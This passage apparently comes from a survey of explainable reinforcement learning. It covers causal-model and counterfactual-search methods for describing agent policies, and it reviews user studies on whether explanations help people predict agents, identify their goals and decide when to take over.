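Here x is the value of one variable at one step, and each term is a bump centred on a value μ. The learned weight w indicates whether being near that value at that time raises or lowers Z. People can view the weights as a heat map, with time on one axis and the variable's value on the other.

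### What the causal models revealed

Kekić and colleagues first tried nTCR on ten artificial systems with known answers, and it recovered those answers. They then studied two agents that had learned to swing a pendulum upright. The map for one agent showed that it did better swinging the pendulum clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. They confirmed the difference by comparing the average reward of runs that started on each side.

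The other agent often let the pendulum tip over in one direction and then swung it all the way round again. According to the ω map, more negative torque, a push in the opposite direction, would improve its reward. An earlier version of the method, which can only represent straight-line relationships between each variable and Z, also found this but missed the first agent's clockwise bias.

The researchers also applied nTCR to a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. The maps linked high reward to swinging the arm back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low reward to swinging forward too early. The maps also suggested that the robot had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced near the net. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with the maps.

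The researchers changed only the actions, so an intervention directly supports the advice about torque. The findings about the ball's path come from natural variation between runs. That is less of a problem for the pendulum's starting position, which the environment chose at random.

These findings all concern why an agent gets more or less reward, not how it chooses its actions. Randomly changing the key agent's moves would show that missing the key lowers its reward. But in the usual levels this would be true of both the key-seeking and red-seeking agents, so we couldn't tell from the causal model which one we had.

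The method also needs many runs. For each policy, the researchers used ten million, with 100 runs for each of 100,000 series of changes. Collecting them took about 150 processor-core hours for each pendulum agent and 3,400 for the table tennis robot. Each pendulum run had 200 steps, so analyzing an agent took two billion steps, compared with one million to train it. Collecting this much data is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot.

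The size of the changes also matters, because small ones can get lost in the natural variation between runs and large ones stop the policy from behaving normally. The researchers chose changes just below the size at which performance drops noticeably. They prove that an exact solution is essentially unique for a certain class of systems, but the proof doesn't cover agents in general. They also suspect that many solutions could fit equally well if the changes leave part of the possible range untested.

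### Searching for the states where an action changes

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, ask a narrower question about a single action: how far can the state change before the agent does something else? Their method works for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. It needs no access to the network, but someone has to describe each state as a list of variables, such as the agent's row and column or the colour of an object. The distance between two states is

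d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + Σ 1[xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ].

The first sum covers numerical variables and the second covers categorical ones. Moving an object two squares counts as 2, and changing its colour counts as 1.

The search starts from the state of interest and works outwards:

1. Ask the policy what it would do in the next state in the queue.
2. If the action is the same as in the original state, add this state to the "robustness region" and put its untested neighbours in the queue.
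3. If the action is different, record the state as part of the boundary and do not search beyond it.
4. Continue until the queue is empty.

The robustness region is the connected set of states in which the action stays the same. The boundary states closest to the starting state are the minimal counterfactuals, which show the smallest changes that lead to a different action. Because the program runs the policy itself on every state, it avoids the errors of a model that only approximates the policy.

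Suppose the key agent moves right towards a red key, and the list of variables includes the colours of the key and a ball. If making the key blue leads to another action, the search will find that change, which has a distance of 1, and expose the agent's dependence on colour. But if the list omits colour, the search can't find this dependence, however many states it tests.

### Results and limits of STACHE

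Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method in Taxi, a game on a five-by-five grid in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They compared the policy before training, halfway through and at the end.

| Situation | Stage of training | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger | Untrained | North, into a wall | 9 |
| Taxi is at the passenger | Halfway | Pick up | 3 |
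| Taxi is at the passenger | Finished | Pick up | 3 |
| Passenger is elsewhere | Halfway | North, the wrong way | 1 |
| Passenger is elsewhere | Finished | South | 125 |

For the trained policies, the states in the region for "pick up" differed only in destination, which doesn't affect whether the taxi should pick up the passenger. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, which is good evidence that the choice depends on both being in the same place. By contrast, the finished policy's action stayed "drive south" across a wide range of passenger locations and destinations.

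The researchers conclude that regions shrink during training for actions that require precision and grow for ordinary navigation, but they illustrate this with only two Taxi states. Region size alone is weak evidence of skill, because the untrained policy had a larger region than the trained ones in the pick-up state, and a policy that always went north would have the largest region possible.

They also examined an agent crossing an empty room in MiniGrid. In one state, its decision to move forward had a region of 16 states. In another, the region had only two, which the researchers describe as a lack of confidence. But a region can also be small on a good route, because the agent should sometimes turn if it is one square further on. To judge the agent's confidence, we would need the probabilities it gave to each action.

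Some states in a region may never occur. For example, only 404 of Taxi's 500 possible states are reachable. Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately include unreachable states because they can reveal what the policy responds to. But training gives the agent no reason to act sensibly in those states, so a strange action there may be weak evidence of its usual behaviour. Reporting which states in a region are reachable would help.

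The search also takes a lot of computation when the region is large. A shorter version stops once it has found all the closest changes that alter the action, but it doesn't map the whole region. Both versions explain only the next action, whereas a high-level description needs to predict the next task. We could adapt the search by running the agent from each state to see which object it reaches first. In the ten-by-ten key game, an agent, a key and a ball can be arranged in 970,200 ways. At about 30 actions per run, testing all of them would take roughly 29 million decisions, not counting changes of colour.

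## Testing whether people understand the agent better

A description can match a policy closely and still be useless to its reader. A decision tree with thousands of branches might reproduce every move of the key agent, but nobody could use it to predict where the agent will go next. "It fetches the key and opens the door" is short and familiar, so people would probably accept it even for the agent that goes to anything red. Tests without human participants can show that this short description is wrong for that agent, but they can't show that the tree is unreadable.

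Studies with people are fairly rare. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers in an earlier survey included one.

### What the studies measure

| Measure | Typical question | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Did the explanation help you understand? | People like the explanation |
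| Trust | Is the agent reliable? | People would rely on the agent, whether or not they should |
| Prediction | What will the agent do next? | People can anticipate the agent in the situations tested |
| Goal identification | Which goal is the agent pursuing? | People can connect behaviour to a task |
| Choice between agents | Which agent should play for you? | People can match an agent to a job |
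| Stepping in | Would you take over here? | People know where the agent fails |

Satisfaction and trust are the easiest to measure, because people only have to rate statements. For example, participants gave the local causal graphs in *CausalXRL* average ratings of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for being reliable. These averages could have come from as few as eight participants, and they don't measure whether anyone understood the agents correctly.

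### Empty explanations can satisfy people

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether satisfaction ratings can detect an explanation with no content. Their 189 participants had to choose the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the correct answer after choosing. One group saw nothing else, another also read text that only restated known facts, and a third also read the real reasons for the answer. All three groups then did ten test cases without help.

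People who had read the real reasons made smaller errors than those who had read the empty text (p = 0.0025), but the two groups were equally satisfied. The difference in errors between people who had read the real reasons and people who had no explanation was not quite significant (p = 0.07), although those with the real reasons earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy. The explanations were about a pension formula rather than a learned policy, but there is no obvious reason why people would be better at judging explanations of an agent.

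*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also found no significant difference in satisfaction between empty and informative explanations. It suggests that beginners don't know enough to recognise a good explanation. Trust can also fail to distinguish the two. Shymanski and colleagues report that, in a study by Eiband and colleagues, real and empty explanations increased trust in a recommendation system equally.

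### Predicting the next action

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020), an early study of a learned policy, used an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II. The researchers drew a graph of which quantities in the game affect which others, and a program learned the strength of each effect. The program could then use the graph to explain that the agent builds supply depots because having more of them helps it destroy enemy units and buildings.

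The 120 participants, 30 in each group, watched five clips of the agent and then predicted its next action in eight new ones. A correct answer scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would get 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
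| None, only the clips | 8.53 |

The causal explanations did significantly better than the last two conditions. Participants did slightly worse on the four clips that required them to combine several explanations. But they did not rate the causal explanations significantly higher than either alternative for helping them understand. Trust didn't differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not be a trustworthy player, in which case more trust would have been a mistake.

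The graph describes how actions affect the game, so it might help people predict any sensible player, not just this one.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared people's predictions of an agent's behavior with their descriptions of it. The agent made 14 decisions about which of four objects to attack. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, saw the game alone, with saliency maps, with bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, or with both. They predicted each decision before seeing any explanation of it, and at the end they described how the agent made its choices.

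People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw only the game (p = 0.005). Their predictions were not consistently better, and for three of the decisions they were the least accurate group while the game-only group was the most accurate. Some of them complained about the amount of information, and the group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

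Explanations also helped more with some decisions than others. For four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the game-only group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve predictions. For two others, no group did better than guessing, because the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest. An average over all 14 would hide these differences.

The agent attacked its own side only when it had no other option, but the reward bars showed that it expected penalties for attacking its own side even when it was attacking enemies. This was hard to see from the game alone. All eight participants who noticed it had seen the bars.

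### Situations people have not seen

People often learn about an agent from recordings of its normal runs, but these recordings can mislead them about what it will do in other situations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that moves between four connected rooms. It had always started in the same room during training and usually failed when it started in a different one.

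Each participant watched ten videos, then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and had to choose which of three options showed what it actually did next. One false option showed a policy that always succeeded, and the other showed a policy that failed in a visibly different way. In a separate test, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from various rooms.

| Videos shown | Chose the real continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
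|---|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual room | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with moments when the agent was most certain | 15% | 64% |
| Runs from many different positions | 36% | 69% |

In the first test, people who watched ordinary recordings scored far below the 33% that guessing would give. Videos from varied positions prevented this error, but people who watched them scored only just above chance. Each group had only ten people. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed that an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

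The differences in the second test were not significant. Each agent in that test could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the rooms came up equally often, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, which is better than any of the groups did.

### Recognising strategies and choosing between agents

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One had the game's normal reward and focused on blue ghosts, another collected power pills, and the third avoided ghosts. For each agent, participants saw five game images and the action it chose in each. Two of the three participant groups also saw counterfactual versions of these images, altered to change the agent's action. Participants then picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent.

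The average score was 0.8 out of 3 with the original images alone, 1.18 with counterfactuals from an older method and 1.65 with those from the new method. However, people who saw only the original images were more satisfied, giving an average rating of 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for those who saw the older counterfactuals. People who saw the new counterfactuals were no more satisfied than those who saw none, and the one-sided test (p = 0.996) suggests they were less satisfied. Some complained about visual flaws in the images.

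The counterfactuals were often false. In computer tests, the new method's images changed a Pac-Man agent's action as intended only 46–59% of the time, and the older method's 20–28%. The images may still have helped people by drawing their attention to the objects that mattered. So a better score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, even when the score measures people's understanding rather than their satisfaction.

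Huber and colleagues may have increased the difference between groups by removing inattentive people from some groups but not others. They recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded none from the group without counterfactuals, two from the older method's group and seven from the new method's. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, a criterion that could not apply to the group that had none.

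Knowing an agent's strategy did not help people choose between agents. When Huber and colleagues asked which agent would score more points or survive longer, the three groups did about equally well. Answering this question also requires knowledge of the game. An agent that hunts blue ghosts can earn more points than one that survives longer, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

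Towers and colleagues asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from a single explanation. Of the four Pac-Man agents, one had learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table counts "confident" and "very confident" answers together.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
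|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the written action almost as well as the video, but with the written action they were barely better than chance at identifying the goal. They gave the expected rewards the lowest rating for understanding, but their accuracy with them was the second highest. That accuracy came mostly from the agent that tried to lose a life, which was the only one with negative rewards.

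With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The researchers suggest that networks rely on different parts of the screen for a goal than people do. People who read the agent's next action often chose "survive" or "eat dots", perhaps because they didn't expect losing to be an agent's goal.

This is harder than the Pac-Man test of meta-states, which offered only two goals. The best explanation here was a video, which shows why recordings are a hard baseline to beat. In the SySLLM study, too, people preferred written summaries to video clips but did not identify agents significantly better with the summaries than with the clips.

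### Deciding when to step in

Someone who supervises an agent needs to know when to take over. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) describes a person who can take over for a fixed number of steps at a cost c. Taking over is worthwhile only if it raises the expected return by more than c, so taking over too often is also a failure.

The researchers tested this with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway but, in the leftmost lane, only accelerated or only slowed down. Each participant watched a summary made of five recordings. To score a summary, the researchers trained a model on its recordings and measured how well the model predicted the car's actions in other recordings. Participants then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one where they would take over. The 160 participants did better with a high-scoring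 summary than with a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

The study had no group without a summary, so we can't tell whether the good summary helped people or the poor one misled them. Participants also had to choose one scene from each pair, so the test couldn't show whether they would take over too often or too rarely when watching a moving car.

In a pilot study, people paid too much attention to crashes. If a summary contained a crash, they tended to match it to other scenes with crashes, regardless of the car's speed or lane changes. A few dramatic recordings can therefore give people a false idea of the policy.

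### How observers misread learning agents

People who watch an agent during training also have to interpret behaviour that is still changing. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people and then collected 816 written answers from another 34. Those 34 watched simulated robots learn to clean a room or push a box of medicine across a table. Their estimates of the robots' progress broadly followed the real progress.

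Their explanations were less reliable. One explanation in the interviews was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. The questions may have encouraged such answers, since asking what goals a robot has implies that it has some. Some people still replied that it had none.

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) re-examines the written answers and identifies three common misreadings. The right-hand column lists what a task-level description could add to prevent each one.

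| Misreading | What to add |
|---|---|
| Exploration looks random or aimless, or as if the agent isn't learning | How many moves were deliberately random, and what the agent does without them |
| Gradual improvement goes unnoticed, and one mistake suggests that the agent has lost its knowledge | The stage of training, and success rates over many runs |
| The agent seems to put the wrong subgoal first, such as avoiding furniture | The actual reward, and tests in which two subgoals conflict |

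The paper illustrates these patterns with quotations rather than counts, so we can't tell how common each one is. The first pattern arises because many agents choose some actions at random during training to discover better ones. If the key agent did this 10% of the time, about three of its 31 moves would be random, and an observer might invent a reason for each.

Improvement can also be invisible. In the kind of learning that the researchers simulated, an agent that reaches the exit first raises its estimate of the last step before it. It may take many more runs for this change to affect the agent's early moves. The researchers propose showing observers a signal called Insight, the average size of the agent's recent prediction errors:

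Insight = (1/N) · Σ |δ|, where δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here r is the reward just received, Q is the agent's estimate of future return, and the average covers the last N steps. In a simulated cleaning task, the signal peaked before the agent's rewards improved. The researchers have not yet tested whether the signal helps people. It could mislead them, because unpredictable events, such as a lock that sometimes sticks, would keep the errors high after the agent had stopped improving.

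All these studies suggest that when people don't know something about the agent, they assume that it plays sensibly and wants what they would want. A description should therefore start with the cases where this assumption fails. For example, readers will guess that the key agent collects keys, but not that it walks past a blue one.

### Designing a new study

Suppose we want to test a description of the version of the key agent that goes to anything red. All participants watch the same recordings of ordinary levels, and each group gets a different text:

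| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Recordings only | None |
| Correct description | "It goes to red objects, whatever their shape." |
| Wrong description | "It goes to the key, whatever its colour." |
| Empty description | "It chooses moves that help it finish the level." |

Participants say which object the agent will reach first, which tests their understanding of tasks better than asking them to predict the next button press. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) similarly asked people which tasks could happen next. Most test levels should contain a blue key and a red ball, but a few should contain a red key and a blue ball so that people can't score well by always answering "ball".

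If people predict no better with the correct description than with recordings alone, the description has added nothing useful. If people with the wrong description predict just as well as people with the correct one, they may have ignored the descriptions, or the test may be too easy. If they also rate the wrong description just as highly, we can't use satisfaction ratings to determine which description is right. The researchers should tell participants afterwards which descriptions were misleading.

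Participants should also state how sure they are of each answer, as a percentage. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage of answers they get right. For example, a description might raise accuracy from 40% to 50% but confidence from 60% to 90%. Overconfidence would then double from 20 to 40 points, which could make a supervisor less likely to step in when necessary.

Some details can undermine a good design:

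- **Sample size:** Huber and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 people per group to detect an effect of 0.7 standard deviations. An effect half that size would need about four times as many.
- **Exclusions:** The rules should be the same for every group, and the researchers should set them before collecting data.
- **Presentation:** In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, most of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, so people without explanations had a different experience. Every group should have a similar screen and the same amount of time.
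- **Order:** In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, each person tried both methods, and the researchers varied the order. This reduces the effect of differences between people, but it wouldn't work for the key agent, because anyone who read both descriptions would realise that colour was the point of the test.
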